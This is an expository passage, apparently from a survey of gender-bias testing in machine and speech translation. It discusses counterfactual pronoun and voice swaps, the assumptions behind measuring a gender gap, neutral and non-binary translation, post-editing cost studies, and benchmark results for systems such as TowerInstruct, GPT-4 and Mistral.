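This check is enough for testing whether the topic changes a model's answer while the voice stays the same, as Liu and colleagues did, but not for testing the effect of swapping voices. Each language had only one male and one female voice, and these could also differ in speed, clarity or accent. If a system translated them differently, any of those differences might be responsible.

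Voice conversion, which makes an existing recording sound like another speaker, might seem to solve this because the wording and timing can stay almost the same. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of bias in speech systems, warn that it doesn't isolate gender either. They write the test as

difference between *M*(*X*) and *M*(*T*(*X*)) ≤ ε

where *X* is the recording, *T* converts it to the other gender, *M* is the system and ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept. According to Lin and colleagues, no current method can change gender alone, and conversion leaves detectable traces in the sound. A system could fail the test because it reacts to those traces.

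The formula also needs care in translation. A system that uses "nato" for every speaker passes because its output never changes. A system that uses "nata" for the female voice and "nato" for the male voice fails, though it may have given both speakers the form they want. Testing whether the voice determines the form also doesn't settle whether it should.

Researchers can estimate how much of a change in translation comes from the conversion itself by also converting each recording to another voice of the same gender. Suppose converting women's recordings to male voices switches 30% of the feminine endings to masculine, while converting them to other female voices switches 12%. Researchers could then attribute only about 18 points to gender. The estimate assumes that both conversions distort the sound equally, which researchers can check by transcribing the recordings and comparing the error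 rates. They can also check that words unrelated to gender have the same translation in both versions.

The conversion has to change formants as well as pitch, since Conti and colleagues found that formants mattered more. It could follow the method Gaido and colleagues used in 2023 to alter training data. To make a male voice sound female, they drew a new median pitch from a normal distribution with a mean of 250 Hz and a standard deviation of 17 Hz, scaled the whole pitch contour to match, and raised the formants by 20%. To make a female voice sound male, they used a mean of 140 Hz and a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and lowered the formants by 20%. They didn't use these recordings to test systems, so listeners would still need to confirm that the results sound natural and like the intended gender.

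Another option is to have many women and men read the same sentences. This avoids artificial-sounding speech, but speakers still differ in ways unrelated to gender, so the number of speakers matters more than the number of sentences.

A voice can also be made gender-ambiguous rather than switched to the other gender. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) tried this with general speech models, not translation systems, and used gender classifiers to check the converted voices. The models still gave male-leaning responses to questions involving stereotypes, so the speaker's voice may not have been the source of the bias. But a speech model might still pick up gender cues that the classifiers miss.

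## What must be true for the gap to count as bias?

A gender gap is a difference between two percentages. To call it gender bias, researchers have to assume that:

1. The swap changes nothing but gender.
2. Each version of the sentence has one right answer.
3. The masculine and feminine forms are equivalent in the target language.
4. Two genders are enough.
5. In speech, a voice shows the speaker's gender.
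6. Gender can change while everything else stays the same.

None of these conditions is entirely true. Some of the failures distort the gap by a few points, and a better test set can remove them. Others limit what we can conclude from a gap, whatever its size.

### Nuns, names and implausible sentences

In one MT-GenEval sentence, "dour nuns" scarred a girl at school, and in the masculine version, "dour monks" scarred a boy. The annotators had to change every gendered word, so the swap affects the teachers as well as the child, and either change could cause a difference between the two translations.

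"Nuns" and "monks" also differ in more than gender. The French references use "religieuses" and "moines", but "sœurs" and "nonnes" are good translations of "nuns" too. BLEU would count them as misses, so the feminine version could score lower even if the system treated both genders equally. Researchers can check for this by calculating the gap separately for pairs in which only pronouns change. If the gap is much larger where nouns change too, vocabulary is a likely cause.

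First names have a similar problem, because replacing "Emily" with "Jack" may also change the person's apparent age, class or nationality. *GATE*, a Microsoft test set by Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, counts a first name as a gender cue only when it belongs to a well-known public figure. MT-GenEval leaves out first names but keeps surnames, which can also reveal gender. The sentence "Hasanova was the chief brigadier in 1970" counts as leaving gender open when read on its own, but a reader familiar with Azerbaijani surnames would guess that Hasanova is a woman, since a man would usually be "Hasanov".

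Even words that don't state a gender can influence a system. Stanovsky and colleagues added "handsome" before the men in WinoMT and "pretty" before the women. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. If an annotator changed "she" to "he" in a sentence about a "pretty baker" but kept the adjective, "pretty" would still hint that the baker was a woman.

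Ordinary sentences probably contain weaker hints of this kind. In the contextual part of MT-GenEval, the sentence to be translated has no gendered words, and half of the people are women. A system given only that sentence should be right about half the time. Currey and colleagues found that their basic systems scored between 62.5% and 66.7%, and suggest that the systems used words that correlate with gender. MT-GenEval's lenient scoring may explain part of the excess over 50%.

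A sentence originally written about a man may include other details that fit a man better than a woman. In extreme cases, swapping the gender makes the sentence implausible, as when "she breastfed her son" becomes "he breastfed his son". If a system translates the second version badly, the cause may be the odd content rather than gender bias.

Researchers can estimate this effect if they know which version came first. Let *g*M be the gender gap on pairs whose original was about a man, and *g*F the gap on pairs whose original was about a woman. If the original version has the same advantage in both cases, then

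gap without the advantage = (*g*M + *g*F) / 2

If the gaps are 14 and 4 points, the system favours men by 9 points, and the advantage of the original version adds 5 points to one gap and subtracts 5 from the other. Templates avoid this problem because neither version is the original.

### Sentences with several right answers

People don't always agree on the right answer, even when the text states the person's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues report roughly 95% human agreement on the coreference sentences behind WinoMT. When Currey and colleagues had translators judge the gender in correct human references, the translators accepted between 91.4% (Portuguese) and 98.3% (French) of them. A perfect system judged the same way could therefore score several points below 100%. This hardly affects a gap of 20 points, but it matters when researchers compare two strong systems.

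When the source leaves a person's gender open, more than one translation is correct, so Rarrick and colleagues list every valid combination of genders. For "I know a Turk who lives in Paris", GATE has two Italian translations, "Conosco una turca che vive a Parigi" and "Conosco un turco che vive a Parigi". A sentence has 2^*k* translations if it mentions *k* people whose genders are open and independent, and the translation marks all of them. "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer" has only two, because both nouns describe the speaker.

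Linguists compiled about 2,000 examples for each of Spanish, French and Italian. Depending on the language, 18% to 34% of the examples involve more than one person or group whose gender is left open.

GATE tests a rewriter, a program that takes the English sentence and one translation and must produce the version in the other gender. Only an exact match counts, because changing only some of the gendered words usually makes the sentence ungrammatical or changes its meaning. In March 2023, for example, Google Translate offered two translations of the nurse sentence, but "nurse" was feminine in both and only "lawyer" changed.

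The rewriter may also decline to offer an alternative. Precision is the share of its attempts that are right, and recall is the share of all sentences for which it produces the right alternative. In 2023, Microsoft's own rewriter had a precision of 91% to 97%, but its recall was much lower:

| Language | Recall, feminine to masculine | Recall, masculine to feminine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 50% | 40% |
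| French | 28% | 27% |
| Italian | 47% | 32% |

Recall was low partly because the rewriter skipped sentences longer than 20 words. In Spanish and Italian, it was also better at supplying a missing masculine version than a missing feminine one. Rarrick and colleagues think this is because a translation model scores the candidates in the last step, and such models tend to favor masculine forms. Offering both versions removes the need to guess the gender, but the program that writes the second version can have its own gender gap.

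### Words without a matching form

The Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and the French "soldat" (soldier) have feminine forms, "sastra" and "soldate", although Stanovsky and colleagues state that they don't. Both feminine forms are much rarer than the masculine words, which people also use for women. A system that writes "sastre" for a woman may therefore be following normal usage, which makes this weaker evidence of bias than writing "panadero" (baker) for a woman, since the feminine "panadera" is common.

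Other nouns have the same form for men and women. In one WinoMT sentence, a counselor praises a female guard, and Google Translate's French version has "la garde" and then "l'a louée" (praised her). "Garde" can refer to a man or a woman, but the article and the participle are both feminine, so a scorer that checked only the noun would miss the gender. The French "artiste" also has one form, and in "l'artiste" the article doesn't show the gender either.

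Some nouns keep the same grammatical gender whether they refer to a man or a woman. Rarrick and colleagues give the Italian examples "la guardia" (guard), "la spia" (spy) and "la recluta" (recruit), which are feminine even for men. "Persona" is feminine in both Spanish and Italian, so a Spanish speaker can describe a man as "una buena persona, pero un mal amigo" (a good person but a bad friend), using a feminine noun and then a masculine one.

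These nouns can create a gap where there is no bias. Suppose an Italian system translates every guard as "la guardia" and makes no mistakes. Software that reads grammatical gender would mark all the male guards as wrong and all the female guards as right. Guard is one of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, so if every occupation had the same number of pairs, masculine accuracy would be 97.5% and feminine accuracy 100%, a gap of 2.5 points in favour of women.

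A similar fault affected the *Multilingual Holistic Bias* data from 2023. Tan and colleagues point out that its scoring counted "soy una persona rica" as overuse of the feminine, although the phrase can describe anyone. Removing such cases made the test fairer but left only 17% of the evaluation data. The remaining sentences all contained the nouns "veteran" or "kid", in the singular or plural, so the test now covers far fewer kinds of people.

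Speakers also use the two genders differently. Spanish, French and Italian traditionally use the masculine for a mixed group or for someone whose gender the speaker doesn't know, so a masculine translation of "Where can I find a good doctor?" doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker wants a male doctor. Critics reply that these masculine forms still make people think of men. Rarrick and colleagues therefore include feminine versions of most such sentences, with a label so that others can leave them out. The linguists applied the label consistently only in Italian, where it covers 229 sentences.

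This convention explains some, but not most, of the missing feminine alternatives. Rarrick and colleagues ran 200 GATE sentences through Microsoft's translation system and rewriter, and another company's online system. When they counted only sentences whose speaker would probably know the person's gender, recall rose from 41% to 50% for Microsoft's system and from 14% to 21% for the other.

In a swapped pair, where the text states the person's gender, the convention is no defence.

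### People who are neither men nor women

The gap formula compares only two groups. Currey and colleagues call this the main limitation of MT-GenEval, and Rarrick and colleagues restricted GATE in the same way for simplicity. For a non-binary person, someone who is not exclusively a man or a woman, the masculine and feminine forms may both be wrong. A system could have a gap of zero and never translate references to such a person correctly.

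The right answer is also harder to define, because many languages have no established neutral forms. Some speakers use new ones, such as the Spanish pronoun "elle". A translator can also rephrase the sentence to avoid showing the speaker's gender. For example, "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" could become "la mia città natale è Mumbai, dove ho passato l'infanzia" (my native city is Mumbai, where I spent my childhood).

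*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* introduced mGeNTE, a benchmark for this kind of gender-neutral translation. Translators wrote neutral references for it in several languages, including German and Greek, as examples of good neutral translation.

The older tests don't recognise a neutral translation as a separate result. Suppose a system always found natural neutral wording and never used any of the gendered words in the references:

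| Scoring method | Accuracy for both genders | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WinoMT | 0% | 0 |
| MuST-SHE, all annotated words | 0% | 0 |
| MuST-SHE, covered words | Undefined | Undefined |
| MT-GenEval | 100% | 0 |

The same translations could therefore score 0% or 100%, and the gap would say nothing about their neutrality.

Neutral wording suits a person referred to as "they" or a sentence that doesn't specify gender. But if the source refers to a woman as "she", a neutral translation leaves out her gender, which may matter in a text about the first woman to hold an office.

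Researchers could therefore report accuracy separately for feminine forms where the source has "she", masculine forms where it has "he", and neutral forms where it has singular "they". Without the third figure, the gap is still evidence about how a system treats women compared with men, but not about how it treats anyone else.

### Voice and misgendering

In their 2023 paper on speech translation, Gaido and colleagues use "gender" to mean the linguistic forms a person prefers, not the person's gender identity. By this definition, a speaker's voice can make one form more likely to be right, but only the speaker's preference determines which form is right.

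The argument for using the speaker's voice is that it helps most speakers. Microsoft's system usually misgendered women until Bansal and colleagues retrained it to use the voice, after which it usually got them right. Ignoring the voice isn't neutral, because the system still has to output a gendered form, and it usually outputs the masculine.

The argument against dismissing a small gap is that the errors fall repeatedly on the same people, such as transgender speakers. Suppose a system mistakes the voices of 10 out of 1,000 women for male voices. If it misgenders all ten every time they speak, feminine accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The gender gap would barely change, even though the system would be useless to these women for describing themselves.

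A system can avoid the inference by asking speakers which forms they want and passing the answer to the model as a label. But even when Gaido and colleagues trained a model with labels from the start, it followed a feminine label less reliably for male voices, using the right form for 69.0% of covered words, compared with 84.0% for female voices, although the wording of the talks may explain part of the difference. A woman with a low voice could therefore ask for feminine forms and still get them less often than other women.

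Gaido and colleagues also tried to make the model ignore the voice by training its encoder to remove information about the speaker's gender. With a male voice and a feminine label, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.7%, and BLEU on the whole test set fell from 27.2 to 24.9. The model used the masculine more often instead of relying more on the label.

Asking the speaker isn't always possible, for example with an archive recording or a meeting full of strangers. A developer could then offer both versions or use neutral wording, and rely on the voice only as a last resort.

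The assumption matters less for MuST-SHE than for tests with artificial voices. The MuST-SHE labels come from the pronouns in the speakers' profiles, so the right answer doesn't depend on how anyone sounds. With a synthetic voice, there is no speaker whose pronouns could settle the answer, so the experimenter decides which form counts as right, even when the recording passes every check on its perceived gender.

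### Changing one fact about a person

The remaining assumption, that gender can change while everything else stays the same, has a long history in research on discrimination. In a 2004 audit study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically black or white names and compared how often the applicants were called back. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), audit studies, definitions of algorithmic fairness and the US Supreme Court all suggest a counterfactual test of this kind.

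Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the idea into a definition. An algorithm's prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ*A*←*a* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ*A*←*a*′ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every alternative group *a*′. Here *A* is the protected attribute, such as gender, *X* is everything else the algorithm knows about the person, and Ŷ is the prediction. The arrow means that the attribute is set to a particular value.

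The definition requires only the things that the attribute doesn't cause to stay the same. In one example, drivers of a certain race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, so an insurer charges more to cover red cars. Changing a driver's race would change the likely colour of their car, and therefore the price, so the price is unfair. By contrast, a pronoun swap changes nothing else in the sentence, even when the person's life would probably have been different if they were of the other gender.

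Kusner and colleagues apply the test to individuals because averages can hide unfairness. An algorithm could strongly favour half the people and strongly disfavour the other half, with no average effect. The system that follows stereotypes has a gender gap of zero, which hides its errors in the same way.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that such models treat sex as a trait that exists separately from its social effects. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. A standard causal model treats the choice of department as one effect of sex and an admissions officer's preference as another. It also assumes modularity,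 which means that researchers can change either effect without changing the other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to asking what effect being Catholic has apart from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection. These are part of what makes it Catholicism, not effects of it. In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If that association disappeared, the category of sex would change, and so might its other effects.

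They also ask why treating people differently by sex is wrong in a special way. An admissions officer who rejected everyone with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but this wouldn't be discrimination in the usual sense because earlobes have no wider social meaning. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already argued that discrimination is a concept that both describes and evaluates. A counterfactual difference can't establish discrimination without an account of what the category means and a moral theory of fair treatment.

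Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that the answer to a counterfactual question may depend on what is held fixed. To decide whether a woman called Nora would have got a loan if she weren't Latina, someone has to choose, for example, whether to imagine her with the same income or with the income she would have had in a different life. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't reject all counterfactuals, but they want researchers to state what they take the social category to be, what they hold fixed and why.

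Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this, calling it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex can't be causes and noting that an experimenter can randomise the names on job applications. Such an experiment changes only how an employer perceives an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race either. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend their own objection to studies of perceived race.

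### Editing a sentence

A pronoun swap avoids much of this dispute because nobody has to imagine a woman as a man. Both sentences exist, so the experimenter can have the system translate both and compare the results. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) defends its tests in this way, noting that they change words, not people's identities.

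Garg and colleagues tested programs that detect toxic comments. One gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They call a program fair if its score for a sentence differs from its score for each swapped version by no more than a set amount.

Garg and colleagues warn that some swaps should change the result. "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" usually isn't, so a program that gave both the same toxicity score could fail to protect gay people. They therefore focus on non-toxic comments, where such pairs should be rarer, and on templates in which the swapped word shouldn't matter.

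Translation has asymmetric pairs too. In Spanish, "hombre público" is a man in public life, but "mujer pública" is an old expression for a prostitute, so a good translator might use different wording for a woman in public life. A test that required everything except the gender endings to stay the same would count the different wording as bias.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions are easier to answer for a pronoun than for a voice:

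| Question | Pronoun swap | Voice swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the experimenter change? | A word | Pitch, formants and other features of the sound |
| What stays fixed? | All the other words | The wording and, ideally, speed, clarity and accent |
| Who decides which form is right? | The writer, by using "he" or "she" | The speaker, whose preference may be unknown |
| What does the test leave out? | How gender affects what people write about | Speakers whose voices don't match their gender |

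The objection about social meaning still applies when interpreting a pronoun swap. A system that changes "carpenter" to the feminine less readily than "secretary" is responding to the pronoun and the occupation together. Its training texts associate carpentry with men, so researchers can't neatly separate the error due to gender from the error due to the job. They can only measure how much the pronoun changes the output for each occupation.

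Whether the gap counts as bias is also a moral question. If a system translated sentences about tenants worse than sentences about residents, most people would call it a defect, not discrimination. A gap between women and men is more serious because it adds to other ways people treat women as exceptions in certain jobs. The test can't measure how the gap adds to that treatment.

Bias is easier to establish in translation than in hiring or lending, where people disagree about what the right decision would have been. If the English refers to a baker as "she" and the Spanish describes a man, the translation is wrong under any theory of gender. Researchers then need only the modest moral assumption that women and men are entitled to equally accurate translations.

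### What better tests can fix

Researchers can repair most of the faults in the test sentences and words by changing only pronouns, removing occupations that lack two usable forms, and separately scoring sentences that leave gender open. The remaining errors should then amount to a few points, which could produce a gap of two or three points but couldn't explain Llama2's gap of 57.5 points on WinoMT in Italian. These repairs reduce what the test covers, as when Tan and colleagues were left with two nouns.

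The gap between masculine and feminine sentences doesn't measure how well a system works for non-binary people, or for speakers whose gender it gets wrong from their voices, even if the set of pairs is larger or cleaner. Those groups need separate tests, with gender-neutral reference translations or with gender labels that the speakers chose themselves.

The philosophical objections don't invalidate the measurement, but they limit what can be claimed from it. On a well-built test, a large gap shows that a system gets "she" wrong more often than "he" in sentences of that kind. Calling this unfair is a moral judgement. Few people would dispute that judgement when the text states the gender, but it is more disputable when the text leaves the gender open or only a voice suggests it, because people disagree about what the system should have written.

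## What do the scores say about systems people use?

Every sentence in a gender test set contains gendered words, but most sentences in ordinary text don't. FLORES+ is a general translation benchmark of 1,012 sentences from news, children's and travel sites. Murillo and colleagues found references to people whose gender they could swap in 155 of the English sentences (15%) and 363 of the Spanish ones (36%). A system that got the gender wrong in a tenth of those English sentences would make about 15 such errors per thousand sentences. The true figure would be higher, because Spanish also needs gendered words in some sentences where the English has none.

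Error rates measure only part of what users experience, because someone also has to find and correct the errors. Few researchers have measured that work. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those, the people judged the output as evaluators, not as users.

### The work of correcting a translation

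Savoldi and colleagues gave 88 people English sentences with Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German, and asked them to make only essential corrections. Of the participants, 74 were professional translators and 14 were Italian high-school students. For each set of 250 sentences, they produced one version about women and one about men. Each person edited equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentences and never edited the same output twice.

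The English stated the person's gender in the MT-GenEval set, but only the participants knew it in the others. Each table cell gives the feminine result first. "BLEU gap" is the masculine score minus the feminine score.

| Sentences | Editing time (h:min) | Edits per 100 words | Sentences edited, of 250 | BLEU gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 | 2.0 |
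| Italian, speaker's gender open | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 | 6.4 |
| Italian, other people's gender open | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 | 9.2 |
| Spanish, other people's gender open | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 | 11.0 |
| German, other people's gender open | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 | 10.2 |
| Third row, edited by students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 | 9.2 |

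On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed 3.2 times as many edits. They took longer because more sentences needed editing. In every row, participants spent less time per edited sentence on the feminine versions, probably because many of those edits only changed gender endings.

The ratios for time are somewhat inflated, because a sentence that a participant left unchanged counted as zero seconds, even though someone had to read it. In German, this applied to 210 of the 250 masculine sentences. The result still seems repeatable. When paid translators redid 125 of the Italian sentences that volunteers had edited, the feminine versions took them 40 minutes longer than the masculine ones, compared with 46 minutes longer for the volunteers.

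The first row is the clearest evidence of translation errors, because the English indicated the gender, yet the feminine versions still took 36% longer to edit. In the other rows, the English didn't indicate the gender, so a masculine translation was acceptable. The feminine versions took extra work there because Google Translate used the masculine almost every time. If it had used each gender half the time, the total editing might have been similar, but it would have been split equally between the feminine and masculine versions.

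Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what the difference would cost, using the three Italian sets that professionals edited. They assumed a full rate of €0.09 per English word and a published price scheme that charges 35% of that rate for up to 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for 10 to 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words and the masculine ones 4.6, so editing a set would cost €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one, a difference of 14%.

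This estimate depends heavily on the threshold, since 10.9 is just above it. If each set were priced separately, only the third would cost more in the feminine. Some agencies instead charge a fixed price per word. The customer then pays the same for either gender, but the translator spends almost 1.8 times as long editing the feminine version for the same fee.

The study covers only one system, and its participants knew which gender they needed and could read the translation. Someone who can't read Italian might send a biography with the wrong gender without noticing. That error would take no editing time but could cause more harm.

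### Do automatic scores track the extra work?

For individual sentences, the difference in score between the two genders is only weakly related to the difference in editing work. Savoldi and colleagues found that the BLEU difference had a correlation of −0.19 with the difference in the number of edits and −0.18 with the difference in time per word. A higher BLEU score should mean less work, so a perfect match would be −1. COMET, a neural quality metric, did no better, at −0.12 and −0.17. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that existing bias measures may not reliably reflect the harm to users.

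The scores look more useful for whole sets of sentences. In the table, the set with the smallest BLEU gap also has the smallest difference in edits, and the three sets with the largest BLEU gaps have the largest differences. Across the five sets that professionals edited, the correlation between BLEU gap and difference in edits is 0.87. Five points are weak evidence, especially since the sets contain different kinds of sentences. But BLEU is known to be noisy on single sentences, and developers normally use averages.

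Even a set's average BLEU gap is a poor guide to how much editing users have to do. When the English stated the gender, the gap was only 2 points, but participants edited 59 more sentences in the feminine than in the masculine. The study didn't test gender accuracy or pair accuracy, which might predict editing better because they count gender errors directly. It also used only Google Translate, so it can't show whether switching to a system with a smaller gap would save users time.

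### Short tests and realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares several models that generate English text. Its short test gives a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine next words. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, and the researchers checked which pronouns each text used. Both kinds of test covered the same 40 occupations, taken from WinoBias.

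They calculated three measures. Let *m* and *f* be the masculine and feminine shares for an occupation:

- Skew is the average of *m* − *f*.
- Neutrality is the average of |*m* − *f*|, so opposite preferences don't cancel out.
- Stereotype is the average share of the stereotypical gender minus the average share of the other.

The table shows how closely the ranking of seven models on the short test matched their ranking on each realistic task. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

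| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between the short test and the realistic tasks is 0.12. Scores on the realistic tasks didn't predict each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so the short test's artificiality doesn't fully explain the weak correlation. A model that favoured men in stories might not do so in language exercises.

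These results don't rule out a moderate relationship, because with seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence that the standard tests are reliable proxies for bias in real use.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), also included a test closer to WinoMT, which used WinoBias sentences and asked the model who "he" or "she" referred to. The middle of three sizes of Llama-2 was the least stereotyped on this test but not on any of the three realistic tasks. That is weak evidence too, because a model picked at random from the three would fail to be the least stereotyped on any of those tasks about 30% of the time.

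Lum and colleagues' warning applies only partly to translation. They compared different tasks, such as predicting one word and writing a story, whereas a system in a translation test does the same task it does for its users. A system that ignores "she" in a test sentence may well ignore it in an email. The warning is more relevant when the source leaves the gender open, because the system then has to choose one, much as it does in a story. It also applies to test sentences built from templates, which may be harder to translate than ordinary text.

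### One model on templates and on talks

The numbers in *ConGA* allow a rough check of that last point. A linguist annotated English sentences from TED talks and their Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. Of 1,559 annotated references to people in the English, 356 were masculine, 294 were feminine and 909 (58%) left the gender open. The table includes only references that could be matched to a gendered form in the Italian.

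| English reference | TowerInstruct | mBART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine | 173 right, 0 wrong | 165 right, 2 wrong |
| Feminine | 104 right, 8 wrong | 88 right, 25 wrong |
| Open | 215 masculine, 35 feminine | 221 masculine, 29 feminine |

When the English gave the gender, TowerInstruct translated 93% of these feminine references correctly. On the WinoMT sentences that Manna and colleagues tested in March 2026, the same model got only about 60% of the feminine ones right, excluding translations with no detectable gender. The gender gap on the talks was 7 points for TowerInstruct and 21 for mBART.

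The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because they count different words and many of the English references in *ConGA* had no gendered counterpart in the Italian. But talks often contain more cues to gender than a template does. In one sentence, "women" comes shortly before the "we" that needs a feminine adjective. A WinoMT score may therefore greatly overstate how often a system makes gender errors in talks, while still showing that it has trouble when there is only one cue.

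The masculine default was at least as strong on the talks, where TowerInstruct used the masculine for 86% of the open references with a gendered translation, compared with 75% in WinoMT's "they" sentences. Open references outnumbered masculine and feminine ones combined, so this default may affect more of the output than errors with "she" do.

*ConGA* also includes a misleading summary score. TowerInstruct overused masculine forms, but its F1 was 38.3% for masculine forms and 41.3% for feminine ones, which seems to favour women. The masculine score is lower because every masculine form used for an open reference counts against masculine precision.

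### Into English and across more languages

WinoMT, MT-GenEval and MuST-SHE all test translation out of English. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) also tests translation into English, which accounts for 1,744 of its 3,632 examples. It covers 26 languages and includes passages of up to about ten sentences.

Some of the passages check for errors that the older tests can't detect. The Spanish for "She came right away when she found out because she is a good librarian" begins with "vino", a verb that doesn't show gender. The first cue is "una buena bibliotecaria" at the end, but an English translation has to begin with "she". Other passages are in languages such as Finnish, and the system has to choose the English pronoun based on a noun like "äiti" (mother) in an earlier sentence.

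In December 2023, seven systems translated the passages into English. Their overall accuracy ranged from 92.7% for a small model from Mistral to 99.1% for GPT-4. The researchers also reported each system's lowest accuracy for any combination of gender, language and type of passage:

| System | Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 99.1% | 66.7% |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-001) | 99.0% | 71.4% |
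| NLLB-200, small version | 98.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.9% | 42.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.7% | 14.3% |

All the systems did worse when the translation required "she" than when it required "he". The low figures in the last column show that an average can hide a serious weakness, but they are imprecise. Most are exact multiples of one seventh, so some groups may contain only seven passages. The lowest result among many small groups will also look bad partly by chance.

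Coverage is also uneven. Ten widely used languages have 2,252 examples, while Assamese, Bhojpuri, Lingala and Luganda have 108 between them. Each passage for translation into English mentions only one person with a stated gender, so that software can score the translation by checking its pronouns. Robinson and colleagues don't test translation between two languages other than English.

The older test sets also have problems with sentences about several people. One MT-GenEval sentence mentions "the doctor and some of the patients". In its two Spanish references, the doctor's gender changes but the patients are masculine in both. Savoldi and colleagues had to revise the references for 40 of their 250 Italian sentences with open gender, 28 German ones and 15 Spanish ones, mostly for this reason.

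### A language without "he" and "she"

Murillo and colleagues translated the WinoMT sentences into Basque, which has no gendered pronouns, so the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence became identical. After removing duplicates, they had 1,827 sentences with no gender cue, and they compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country.

One measure is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the share of its translations that are feminine. Into Spanish, it was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A higher correlation means that the system distinguishes better between mostly male and mostly female occupations, but such a system could still use the masculine far too often overall.

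Their second measure therefore looks at the amount of overuse:

masculine overuse = share of masculine translations / share of men in the occupation − 1

For housekeepers, the average score for translations into Spanish was 23.4. Only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, so about 85% of the translations must have been masculine. Tailors scored 12.4, but 7.3% of them are men, which implies that about 98% of the translations were masculine. The score is a poor guide to which occupation is most often translated as masculine, because it rises steeply when few of an occupation's workers are men.

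For translation into Basque, the researchers could use swapped pairs, which they made from the FLORES+ sentences with gendered references. As with translation into English, this mainly tests how well systems translate the rest of the sentence. Quality differed little between the feminine and masculine versions. From Spanish, the fifteen systems' differences ranged from 0.49 points in chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) in favour of the feminine to 0.43 in favour of the masculine. From English, they ranged from 1.50 points in favour of the feminine to almost zero.

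Only five of the 60 comparisons, which also included a second metric, were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. The systems that strongly favoured masculine forms when translating from Basque showed almost no gender gap when translating into it, so a bias score for one direction is a poor guide to bias in the other.

### Test sentences in the training data

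A system may do well on a public test because its training data included the answers. WinoMT has been public since 2019, MT-GenEval uses Wikipedia and MuST-SHE uses TED talks, so text from all three is likely to appear in web data. The risk is greater for MT-GenEval and MuST-SHE because they include reference translations. A model trained on only WinoMT's English sentences would still have to translate them into Italian.

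To reduce the risk of models training on their test passages, Robinson and colleagues used artificially generated passages, including 640 from invented biographies, and recorded where the other material came from. They also put a distinctive string of text, called a canary, in their files so that developers could find and exclude them. Later models may still have trained on the passages, because developers may not filter for the canary and someone may copy the passages without it. The most direct check would be to test a model on new pairs written after its training ended.

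### Current commercial systems

The newest general-purpose commercial models in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in 2025 and have since been replaced. Murillo and colleagues, who published their results in March 2026, ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. The Basque sentences had no gender cue, so the results don't measure how often either model mistranslates "she".

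The best recent evidence on this question is the pair accuracy of the open models that Manna and colleagues tested in November 2026. They cite earlier tests in which the translation-tuned models nearly matched leading commercial systems in general translation quality.

Systems of similar quality can have different gender gaps. In the speech tests by Papi and colleagues, cascades with the language model Aya were among the best for average quality but had a larger gender gap than cascades with Tower+.

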